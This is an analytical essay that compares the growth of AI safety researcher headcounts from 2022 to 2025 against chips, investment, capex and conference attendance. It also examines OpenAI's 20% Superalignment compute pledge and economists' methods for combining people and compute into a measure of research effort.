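Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100.

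| End of year | Installed chips (million H100-equivalents) | Multiple of previous year | AI data-centre power (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 1.57 | 5.6 | 3.56 |
| 2024 | 6.88 | 4.4 | 13.51 |
| 2025 | 17.07 | 2.5 | 29.56 |

The last figure is 61 times the first, which is 3.9-fold growth a year. Stanford HAI reports 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, or 36-fold over three years. The lower rate is safer because the 2022 figure is too small.

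The series adds up chips from the start of 2022, so it omits chips that companies installed before then. If these older chips amounted to 200,000 H100-equivalents, including them would raise the 2022 total from 0.28 to 0.48 million and the 2025 total from 17.07 to 17.27 million, and the growth multiple would fall from 61 to 36. They would make up about 1% of the 2025 total but more than 40% of the 2022 total.

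Amazon, AMD and Huawei also enter the data only in 2024, so some of that year's growth comes from wider coverage. Nvidia's installed chips, which the series covers throughout, grew 8.4-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the total grew 10.9-fold. Part of that gap may reflect faster growth by other designers rather than wider coverage.

By contrast, the end of the series understates growth. Installed capacity rose by 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth. Nvidia's chips alone rose by 0.7 million in the fourth quarter, which could happen only if chips from another designer dropped out of the count. Epoch AI has since estimated that Nvidia sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, while Stanford HAI's chart has 11.4 million. The multiple of 2.5 for 2025 is therefore too low, as would be any growth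 trend that starts at the end of 2024.

Chip counts depend partly on financial information. Stanford HAI warns that the figures come from revenue data, company accounts and analysts' reports, so converting sales into chips requires an estimated price. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, and the estimate based on cloud spending was about a third higher than the one based on the electrical power OpenAI had disclosed. For the end of 2025, the two methods nearly agreed.

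The field's measured growth depends on which physical unit is used. Electrical power grew 34-fold between 2022 and 2025, while compute grew 61-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Stanford HAI calculates power from the same chip sales, so its figures have the same gaps in coverage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in November 2026 that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. A count of 8-bit operations misses some of what makes new chips better at particular jobs.

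Most of this hardware isn't used for the AI development that safety researchers worry about. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 36% of the installed total. Google and its cloud customers use many of the remaining chips, as do Meta's systems for recommending posts and ads, which Epoch AI estimates take about half of Meta's AI chips. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI doubts that the advanced-model teams at Google and Meta use even half of what their parent companies own. Dividing by all installed chips therefore includes a lot of unrelated activity, much as dividing by all job postings that mention AI does.

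### Research chips and customers' chips

Leading developers use most of their own chips for either research or serving customers. Safety researchers compete with other researchers for the research chips, so research compute is the closest of the three measures to a research budget. The table gives the split in dollars, using figures from Stanford HAI and, for OpenAI's 2024 research, Epoch AI.

| Developer and year | Research ($ billion) | Serving customers ($ billion) | Research share |
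|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% |

OpenAI's spending on serving customers grew 4.4-fold in a year, while its research spending grew 1.7-fold. A denominator that combines the two would grow 2.4-fold, mostly because more people used ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products.

Even the growth multiple of 1.7 depends on an accounting assumption. Documents that OpenAI showed to investors listed $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research computing cost at $2 billion and the 2024 total at $5 billion. Stanford HAI's chart uses the $1 billion as reported, which lowers the total to $4 billion and raises the growth multiple to 2.1.

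The Anthropic figures come from press reports, except that Epoch AI deduced the $2.7 billion in the table from reported numbers. It started from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers took the other 60%. Anthropic's later accounts suggest that its split has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. On the Tom's Hardware estimates, research and internal use took at least half of its computing bill in the first half of 2025 and about two-thirds in the first half of 2026. The bill is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

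The two companies' compute figures also differ in what they include for serving customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays for that computing. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its customers in 2025 without charging OpenAI for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that those chips may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including them would lower OpenAI's research share further.

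For the other developers, the split between research and products is mostly guesswork. Google doesn't say how much of its compute goes to Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, with research and products combined. A yearly series for the whole field's research compute would need similar guesses for some of the largest developers.

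### OpenAI's 20%

Developers don't publish how many chips their safety teams use. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The important words are "to date". They fix the amount of compute at 20% of what OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired later. The safety share then shrinks by a simple rule:

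safety share in a later year = 20% ÷ growth multiple of OpenAI's total compute

OpenAI has never said how much compute it had secured by July 2023, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, 103,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of this is 20,600.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | Share from a fixed 20,600 | Chips needed for a constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
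| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 20,600 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 77,200 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 348,600 |

OpenAI could have kept this promise as worded and still devoted only about 1% of its compute to the team by the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute went to research that year, so the team's share of research compute would have been a little over 2%. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. If the base was as large as the whole fleet at the end of 2024, the fixed amount would be 77,200, or 4.4% of the fleet at the end of 2025.

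The one-third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for doesn't shrink like this, because the amount rises with the budget. A fixed pledge is easier for a company to accept because the company knows the full cost when it signs.

OpenAI's promise was also vague about timing. Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, *Fortune*) reported that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. One of his sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. With the base of 103,000 chips, 5% a year is 5,150 chips, or 0.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

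OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before any of these readings could be tested, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The roughly 25 remaining members were moved to other work. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, including requests for spare capacity between the quarterly budget rounds. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the chip shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

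Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Most of the sources said that access to chips worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days, but one said the team had lacked chips from the start. Leike supported their main point under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

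OpenAI later answered that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team, and that it was keeping its commitment. Altman made the same point publicly. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which presented the 20% as part of setting up the new team. It also makes the target much easier to reach, since the compute used to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count towards it.

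## The safety trend under each denominator

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of technical safety researchers rose 17% relative to NeurIPS registrations and fell about 94% relative to the world's installed AI chips. Both results use McAleese's headline counts of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025.

The number of safety researchers doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. NeurIPS registrations grew from 15,390 to 26,382, so the ratio of researchers to registrations rose 17%, from 1.95% to 2.27%. Private investment grew from $113.0 billion to $344.7 billion, so the number of researchers per billion dollars fell 34%, from 2.65 to 1.74. For any denominator, dividing the growth multiple for researchers by the growth multiple for the denominator gives the same answer more quickly, which is 2.0 ÷ 1.71 = 1.17 for registrations and 2.0 ÷ 3.05 = 0.66 for investment.

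The last two columns of the table show how safety staff changed relative to each denominator, first for technical staff (growth multiple 2.0) and then for all safety staff (2.75).

| Denominator | 2022 to 2025 | Growth multiple | Technical staff | All safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science doctorates, US and Canada | 50.6% in five years, scaled to three | 1.28 | +56% | +115% |
| AI talent on LinkedIn | 75% in six years, scaled to three | 1.32 | +51% | +108% |
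| AI doctorates, US and Canada | 22% in two years, scaled to three | 1.35 | +48% | +104% |
| NeurIPS registrations | 15,390 to 26,382 | 1.71 | +17% | +60% |
| NeurIPS submissions | about 10,900 to 21,575 | 1.98 | +1% | +39% |
| Corporate investment | $253.3 billion to $581.7 billion | 2.30 | −13% | +20% |
| Capex of the large cloud companies | $159 billion to $416 billion | 2.62 | −24% | +5% |
| Private investment | $113.0 billion to $344.7 billion | 3.05 | −34% | −10% |
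| Installed AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | about 36 | −94% | −92% |

The number of technical safety researchers, 300 in 2022, would have had to reach 514 by 2025 to keep pace with NeurIPS registrations, 915 to keep pace with private investment, and about 10,800 to keep pace with chips.

The top three rows are rough. The Computing Research Association (CRA) gives growth in doctorates from 2020 to 2025 but no 2022 count, so the table assumes an even pace. The LinkedIn row uses the lowest growth among the fifteen fastest-growing countries. It measures AI workers as a percentage of LinkedIn members, so the number of AI workers grew faster if membership grew. The AI doctorates row uses Stanford HAI's finding that new AI PhDs rose 22% in total between 2022 and 2024, much slower than the 26% a year that the Taulbee shares implied for 2020 to 2023. At 26% a year, AI doctorates would have doubled, exactly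 matching the growth in technical safety staff.

The trend is very different when the denominator is employment at a leading developer. On the LessWrong commenter's figures, OpenAI's staff grew 78% a year, or 5.6-fold over three years, and technical safety staff fell 64% relative to that workforce. Even among denominators that count workers, the trend can be a rise of half or a fall of almost two-thirds, depending on whether the count covers everyone with AI skills or one fast-growing company.

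The capex row uses totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which are within about 1% of the BestBrokers figures for both years.

### Growth rates from other periods

Applying a published growth rate to the wrong years can badly distort the comparison. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 72% a year (90% interval 66% to 78%) to the capex of five cloud companies. Three years at that rate would multiply capex by 5.1, nearly twice the 2.62 from yearly totals, and technical staff would fall 61% relative to capex instead of 24%. But Epoch AI's fit starts in the second quarter of 2023, and capex fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, so the fast growth covers less than three years.

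Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* covers nearly the right period and reports that quarterly capex at the companies that run the largest data centres grew almost 180%, or 2.8-fold, in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. With that figure, the number of all safety staff would have fallen 2% relative to capex, so the 5% rise in the table could easily be a small fall.

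The chip figure also comes from a fitted rate. Epoch AI fitted its 3.3-fold yearly growth to the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not to the installed total. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the installed total ends up growing at the same rate. The 90% interval is 2.7 to 4.1, which gives 20-fold to 69-fold growth over three years. Technical safety staff therefore fell relative to chips by between 90% and 97%.

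The fit may be slightly too steep because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start late. Epoch AI thinks this hardly matters because these designers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Nvidia's sales, which avoid the problem, rose 32-fold, from about 74,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022 to 2.37 million in the third quarter of 2025.

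A later analysis by Epoch AI gives almost the same result. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a 37.5-fold rise over three years (6 × 2.5 × 2.5). The lowest published rate is Epoch AI's estimate that all Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, computing power would have risen 12-fold in three years, and technical safety staff would still have fallen 84% relative to chips.

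### Changing the safety headcount

McAleese's 2022 count is uncertain enough to change several of these results, so the table repeats the comparison for each reading of the technical headcount, using the same denominators.

| Basis of the safety headcount | Growth multiple | NeurIPS registrations | Corporate investment | Capex | Private investment | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, present size since founding | 1.6 | −9% | −32% | −40% | −49% | −96% |
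| Fitted growth of 21% a year | 1.8 | +3% | −23% | −32% | −42% | −95% |
| Headline figures | 2.0 | +17% | −13% | −24% | −34% | −94% |
| 2022 list before rounding | 2.2 | +27% | −5% | −17% | −28% | −94% |
| 2022 list without "Other" | 3.1 | +79% | +33% | +17% | +1% | −91% |
| 2025 list, straight-line growth | 3.8 | +120% | +64% | +44% | +24% | −89% |

With the fitted rate of 21%, technical safety staff grew only 3% relative to NeurIPS registrations. That is much smaller than the likely error in either number, so anyone who uses this rate should report no change.

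The true multiple for technical staff is probably between 2.0 and 2.5. Across that range, safety grew faster than NeurIPS registrations and more slowly than private investment and capex. Relative to corporate investment, the change in safety ranges from a 13% fall to a 9% rise, so the direction of that trend is unclear.

When non-technical staff are included, the safety trend relative to corporate investment depends on which lists are used to count them. Comparing a strict 2022 list of non-technical researchers with a looser 2025 one shows total safety staff growing 2.75-fold, a 20% rise relative to investment. The 2025 lists alone, assuming each organisation has been its present size since it opened, give 680 people in 2022 and 1,093 in 2025. That is 1.6-fold growth, a 30% fall relative to investment.

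The 1.6 is probably too low and the 2.75 too high, and corporate investment sits between the two at 2.30.

### Changing the first and last years

All the figures so far start in 2022 because McAleese made his first count that year. The starting year matters a great deal when the denominator is investment, which peaked in 2021. Private investment fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, so the number of safety researchers per dollar would have risen 39% even with constant headcount. With headcount growing 21% a year, the number per dollar would have doubled.

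The next table shows how technical safety staff changed relative to each denominator from different starting years to 2025. It uses a fitted rate of 21% a year for safety staff, since there is no direct headcount for most of these years. Stanford HAI's chart doesn't clearly label private investment before 2021, and Vanguard's capex totals begin in 2020.

| Starting year | Safety headcount multiple | NeurIPS registrations | Corporate investment | Private investment | Capex |
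|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.7 | −2% | −71% | – | – |
| 2019 | 3.1 | +55% | −44% | – | – |
| 2020 (online) | 2.6 | +124% | −1% | – | −40% |
| 2021 (online) | 2.1 | +39% | +33% | −10% | −32% |
| 2022 | 1.8 | +3% | −23% | −42% | −32% |
| 2023 | 1.5 | −9% | −49% | −56% | −46% |

For starting years from 2020 on, the safety trend relative to corporate investment ranges from a 33% rise (starting in 2021) to a 49% fall (starting in 2023). Someone could therefore start in 2021, when investment peaked, to show safety keeping up with money, or in 2023 to show neglect. The trend relative to capex varies much less with the starting year, because capex rose through the investment slump except for a small dip in 2023.

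Most of the rises relative to NeurIPS registrations are also weaker than they look. The 124% rise from 2020 mainly reflects that year's online conference. The rise from 2019, before the pandemic, is 55%, but virtual tickets have made up part of the total since then.

The 2015 row depends heavily on a guess about the size of a tiny field. The present-size rule gives 56 technical researchers in 2015, while McAleese's reader guessed 30 at most. A rise from 56 to 604 is nearly 11-fold, and from 30 to 600 is 20-fold, while the fitted rate gives only 6.7-fold. Over the decade, NeurIPS registrations grew 6.8-fold and corporate investment grew 23-fold. Safety grew more slowly than corporate investment on all three estimates. The ratio of safety researchers to NeurIPS registrations stayed flat on the lowest estimate and almost tripled on the highest.

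The choice of end year matters as much as the choice of start year. Corporate investment was $253.0 billion in 2024, almost exactly what it had been in 2022, and all of its growth over the three years came in 2025. From 2022 to 2024, using the fitted headcount rate, technical safety staff rose 47% relative to corporate investment, 9% relative to private investment and 14% relative to NeurIPS registrations. They fell only relative to capex (−3%) and chips. Adding 2025 turns the rises relative to both investment series into falls.

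OpenAI's $40 billion round accounts for part of that reversal. Without it, technical staff would have fallen 26% relative to private investment between 2022 and 2025, instead of 34%.

Part of the volatility comes from dividing a stock of people by a yearly flow of money. Total corporate investment since 2013 is closer to a stock. It grew from about $1.17 trillion at the end of 2022 to $2.20 trillion at the end of 2025, a growth multiple of 1.89, so the doubling of technical staff becomes a 6% rise relative to investment. But this total treats a dollar invested in 2013 as still in use in 2025, when much of the early money went into companies and computers that no longer exist. A fair measure would give older investment less weight, which would raise the growth multiple.

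### Starting in 2023

Many claims about neglect concern the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so 2023 is the natural first year. Between 2023 and 2025, NeurIPS registrations grew 1.61-fold, capex 2.70-fold, corporate investment 2.89-fold and private investment 3.30-fold. Installed chips grew 10.9-fold in Stanford HAI's data, or 8.4-fold for Nvidia alone.

McAleese did not count safety staff in 2023, so the numerator for these two years has to be estimated. His 2025 list gives 522 technical researchers in 2023 if each organisation was already its present size, and about 245 if each grew linearly from one person. The headline figures imply about 380 if the doubling happened at a steady rate.

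| Estimate of the 2023 headcount | Growth multiple to 2025 | NeurIPS registrations | Capex | Corporate investment | Private investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present size since founding (522) | 1.2 | −28% | −57% | −60% | −65% |
| Fitted growth of 21% a year | 1.5 | −9% | −46% | −49% | −56% |
| Steady doubling over three years (about 380) | 1.6 | −1% | −41% | −45% | −52% |
| Straight-line growth (about 245) | 2.5 | +53% | −9% | −15% | −25% |

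Technical safety staff fell relative to all three money measures on every estimate, including the one that assumes the fastest growth. The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction because 2023 was the low point for private and corporate investment.

The rise relative to NeurIPS registrations, however, disappears on three of the four estimates. The first estimate is extreme because several large safety groups opened in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research account for 100 of the 604 technical researchers on the 2025 list. Under the present-size rule, all 100 count toward 2023, which leaves little growth for the following two years. McAleese's count also dates from September 2025, so it excludes any organisation that opened later that year.

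### Money and chips per person after 2023

The results change so much after 2023 because money and computing grew much faster than the number of people. Dividing each spending series by NeurIPS registrations shows this without a safety headcount.

| Year | Private investment per registrant ($ million) | Corporate investment per registrant ($ million) | Capex per registrant ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
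| 2021 (online) | 8.5 | 21.1 | 7.7 |
| 2022 | 7.3 | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| 2023 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| 2024 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 22.0 | 15.8 |

Private investment per registrant doubled between 2023 and 2025. It had been falling before 2023, and in 2024 it was still below its 2021 level. Capex per registrant has a steadier trend and rose by two-thirds over the same two years.

Corporate investment gives the weakest evidence. The 2025 figure of $22.0 million per registrant is only slightly above the $21.1 million of 2021, so the growth since 2023 could be a recovery from the slump. The 2021 figure is also too low, because online registration inflated the number of registrants. The longer-term trend is still clearly upward, since corporate investment per registrant was $6.6 million in 2015 and $7.9 million in 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

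OpenAI is the only leading developer with enough public data to compare its staff and compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its staff grew from about 400 to about 3,000 over the same period, according to Aschenbrenner's figure and the LessWrong commenter's. Compute per employee therefore rose from roughly 260 to 580 H100-equivalents, mostly because chips improved. OpenAI's data-centre power grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so power per employee rose by only about a quarter, from about 500 to 630 kilowatts.

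OpenAI's computing bill also grew much faster than its staff. Stanford HAI puts it at $0.42 billion in 2022 and $16.3 billion in 2025, a 39-fold increase. But OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the rest of the industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

Capex seems to have kept outgrowing safety staff in 2026. Vanguard puts the year's capex at $777 billion, 87% above 2025. If safety staff grew another 21%, their number per dollar of capex would fall 35%. Their number per unit of compute capacity would fall by more than half, since capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These are projections, since nobody has published a comparable safety headcount for 2026.

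### Results that hold and results that change sign

Only the fall relative to installed chips holds in every variation. Even if technical safety staff grew 3.8-fold, the fastest estimate, and chips grew only 12-fold, the slowest, safety staff per chip would have fallen 69%. Errors in the safety headcount hardly matter here, because no plausible correction comes close to a 36-fold rise.

The fall relative to private investment is nearly as secure. It holds with the fitted headcount for every starting year from 2021 to 2023, and with every headcount estimate when the series starts in 2023. When the series starts in 2022, it becomes a rise only with the two lowest estimates of the 2022 headcount, both of which probably leave out people who were already working on safety. It also becomes a rise if the series ends in 2024. The results relative to capex are similar, except that the fall narrowly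 holds when the series ends in 2024.

The ratio of safety headcount to corporate investment rises or falls depending on the first year, last year and headcount used, so it is not enough on its own to show a trend in either direction. The ratio to NeurIPS registrations can also rise or fall, but the results for 2022 to 2025 are mostly small rises. A cautious reading is that technical safety has roughly kept pace with conference attendance.

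Safety headcount rose relative to doctorates and LinkedIn's AI talent from 2022 to 2025 on every estimate. On the lowest estimate, growth by a factor of 1.6, technical safety staff rose 22% relative to computer science doctorates and 18% relative to AI talent. The uncertainty comes mostly from the denominators, since AI doctorates grew either 22% in two years or 26% a year.

The results for money, chips, submissions and doctorates are all safety ratios, and the doctorate ratio divides a stock by a flow. Only the comparisons with NeurIPS registrations and LinkedIn's AI talent come close to true shares. Even there, the 2.27% for 2025 isn't a literal share, because many researchers on McAleese's lists don't register for NeurIPS.

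### Safety papers as a check

Papers are the only measure with a matched numerator for several years, from Silva's counts. The safety share of accepted papers rose more than fourfold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of technical safety staff per NeurIPS submission rose 1%.

The paper share also rose fourfold from 2023 to 2025, so changing the starting year does not remove the increase. Silva's looser first-pass definition gives a share about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher. If that gap was the same in both years, the share under the looser definition still more than doubled, from between 3% and 3.5% to about 8%.

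Paper counts and headcounts both indicate that safety has not lost ground to the wider research community, but they differ on how much it has gained. The number of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, from 160 to 1,282, while the estimates of technical headcount grew between 1.2-fold and 2.5-fold. If the researchers McAleese counted had written all of those papers, they would have published about three to seven times as many per person in 2025 as in 2023. AI writing tools may explain some of that increase, but other researchers had them too, and the number of accepted papers at the ten conferences only doubled.

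A more likely explanation is that many of the new authors work in universities and product teams that McAleese's lists leave out. In that case, the headcount growth multiple of 2.0 is too low for safety research as a whole. The number of technical safety staff would need to have grown 3.05-fold since 2022 to match private investment, which is possible if the number of people missing from his lists grew much faster than the number on them. Nobody has a matching count for dollars or chips.

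## Converting money and compute into researcher equivalents

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of people in AI grew slowly while money and chips grew quickly, and most of the disagreement about the safety trend comes from that gap. Economists who study research in other industries have the same problem, and some of them convert the money into people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this to compare research effort across decades in which prices and pay had changed enormously:

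researcher equivalents = research spending ÷ yearly pay of one skilled worker

A research budget of $1 billion is worth 1,000 researcher equivalents at $1 million a year each, or 500 at $2 million. If the budget and pay both double, measured effort stays the same.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the researcher equivalents behind that steady growth rose 18-fold. Under narrower and broader definitions of chip research, the rise was between 8-fold and 26-fold, and for Intel alone it was 347-fold. To isolate chip research under the narrow definition, they weighted each company's budget by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. Intel's share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. A similar weighting could be used to estimate an AI budget from Alphabet's single R&D figure, though AI's share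 of Alphabet's patents may not match its share of the company's R&D spending.

### Whose pay to divide by

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, not by the researchers' own pay. They explained the choice in the 2017 working paper. If a field hires its best people first and weaker ones later, the later hires earn less and add less to spending, so the measure gives them less weight.

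Dividing a developer's spending by the average graduate's pay works when pay follows ability, but in AI pay also depends on bidding between a few rich companies. If a developer pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each and has to double their pay to keep them, while the average graduate's pay rises from $100,000 to $104,000, dividing by graduate pay raises its measured effort from 10,000 researcher equivalents to about 19,200, although its staff hasn't changed. Dividing by the researchers' own pay keeps the figure at 1,000. But that method fails if the developer replaces its staff with better people at twice the pay, because it shows no gain.

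The choice of pay figure can reverse the safety trend. Private investment grew 3.05-fold from 2022 to 2025, and technical safety staff fell 34% relative to it. If pay rose 15% over those years, investment measured in researcher equivalents grew 2.65-fold, and safety staff fell 25% relative to it. If pay doubled, investment grew only 1.5-fold by that measure, and safety staff rose 31% relative to it. The relative decline becomes an increase if pay rose more than 53%, or about 15% a year. Graduate pay almost certainly rose less than that, while pay for sought-after AI researchers could have risen more, but no public data series is good enough to tell.

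### Counting chips as people

The same formula treats spending on computing as if it had paid for researchers. A developer with a $1 billion payroll for 1,000 researchers and a $3 billion computing bill has 4,000 researcher equivalents. If it hires no one but its computing bill rises to $6 billion, it has 7,000.

Bloom and colleagues divided research budgets by pay, although they knew that the budgets also cover equipment and materials. In the growth models they were testing, wages rise in step with output per worker, so an economy that spends a constant fraction of its output on research has a constant number of researcher equivalents, even as its research budget grows every year. Dividing by pay gives the number of people the money could have hired, which is a reasonable measure of how much a society commits to research.

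Researcher equivalents are a poor measure of how much computing researchers have. When the price of computing halves, a developer that still spends $3 billion on it gets twice as much computing but has the same number of researcher equivalents, or fewer if pay has risen.

Dividing a safety headcount by researcher equivalents also understates safety's share, because the denominator includes computing and the numerator doesn't. Say 50 of the developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety and use 5% of its computing. Dividing 50 by the developer's 4,000 researcher equivalents gives 1.25%. Converting the safety team's $200 million in pay and computing gives 200 researcher equivalents and the correct share of 5%. But this divides both sides by the same pay, which cancels out, so the analyst could have divided dollars by dollars from the start. Wage deflation matters only when the fraction compares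 money with people.

### How official statistics keep them apart

National statistical offices avoid this by recording people and money separately. They follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international rulebook for measuring research and development, which gives staff and spending a chapter each. Spending divides further into current costs, which include labour and anything used up within a year, and capital costs. An AI developer that followed the manual would sort its research effort roughly like this:

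| Category | What an AI developer would enter |
|---|---|
| R&D personnel | Researchers, technicians and support staff, as headcounts and FTEs |
| Current spending, labour | The pay of those staff |
| Current spending, other | Chip rental, electricity, outside contractors |
| Capital spending | Chips and buildings that last more than a year, at full price in the year of purchase |

Dividing the labour line by average pay just gives the number of staff. Everything Bloom's method adds to a headcount comes from the other two lines, so an analyst with data in this form could report people and machines separately to show how much of the growth comes from machines.

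The split between current and capital spending matters because developers can rent chips or buy them. If two developers use identical chips for four years, one might rent them for $100 million a year, recorded as current spending, while the other buys them for $400 million, recorded as capital spending in the first year. At $1 million per researcher, the renter has 100 researcher equivalents of computing every year, while the buyer has 400 in the first year and none in the next three. Spreading the purchase evenly over the four years gives both developers 100 a year.

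To compare countries, the OECD combines the spending lines into one main indicator, total R&D spending, often as a percentage of GDP. The staff count is a second, separate measure.

### An index of people and compute

Another way to combine them skips money altogether and multiplies the two quantities:

effort = L^a × K^(1−a)

The index combines the number of researchers, L, and the amount of compute, K, using a weight a between 0 and 1. With a = 1 it is a headcount, and with a = 0 it is a count of chips. It works directly on growth multiples, so it doesn't require deciding how many chips equal one person.

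From 2022 to 2025, the number of people in the field grew about 1.7-fold, judging by NeurIPS registrations, and installed chips grew about 36-fold. With equal weights on people and compute, effort rose 1.7^0.5 × 36^0.5 = 7.8-fold. With a weight on people of a = 0.8 it rose 3.1-fold, and with a = 0.9 it rose 2.3-fold. Technical safety staff doubled, so relative to effort they fell by 74%, 36% or 13%, respectively. They kept up with effort only if a was about 0.95 or more, which gives compute a weight of about 0.05 or less.

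Economists usually set a from budgets. If companies choose their inputs to minimise costs, and this formula describes their research, a equals the fraction of research spending that goes to people. The developer with a $1 billion payroll and a $3 billion computing bill has a = 0.25, which would make effort rise about 17-fold. A university department that spends most of its money on salaries would have a much higher a. The 36-fold figure includes chips used to serve customers or recommend videos, so it probably overstates the growth in research compute.

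Like researcher equivalents, the index needs to apply to both sides of the fraction. Safety's share of total effort is then:

(safety share of people)^a × (safety share of compute)^(1−a)

If a developer puts 10% of its researchers and 5% of its research compute into safety, the safety share is 7.1% with equal weights and 8.7% at a = 0.8. Any weight gives a share between 5% and 10%, so the choice of a matters far less than when the numerator is only a safety headcount. However, the calculation requires the compute share, which developers rarely disclose.

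### Can chips stand in for researchers?

The index assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a laboratory can make up for a shortage of people with more chips, or the reverse, to a fixed degree. Economists measure this degree with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

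When σ is 0, the two inputs only work in fixed proportions. Imagine that every experiment needs one researcher and ten chips. A laboratory with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips gains nothing from another 1,000 chips, because nobody is free to run the experiments. When σ is very high, chips can do the researchers' work and the laboratory can grow by buying either. The index L^a × K^(1−a) is the special case σ = 1, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also assumed before testing the assumption against its data. The general formula is:

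effort = [a × L^s + (1−a) × K^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table applies it to the same growth in people and chips, with a = 0.5 and with both inputs in balance in 2022.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effort, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 7.8-fold |
| 2.58 | 14.7-fold |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 18.9-fold |

When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits growth in effort, and headcount becomes a better denominator as σ approaches 0. Compute dominates when σ is above 1. The number of technical safety staff doubled, which outpaced growth in effort only in the first row.

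The balance between researchers and chips in 2022 matters when σ is low. If the laboratory above had started with 100 researchers and only 500 chips, buying 500 more would have doubled its experiments. The OpenAI safety staff who told *Fortune* that a shortage of chips had held back their work were in this position, and a headcount would have overstated what their team could do.

### What the evidence from AI laboratories shows

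Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for the laboratories themselves. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, which is only plausible if labour can replace compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024, for 27 observations of one company in one year. (The years they list for each company add up to 25.)

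They estimated σ from its definition, by measuring how much compute per employee rose as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. A steep response means the two are substitutes. They found σ = 2.58, well above 1.

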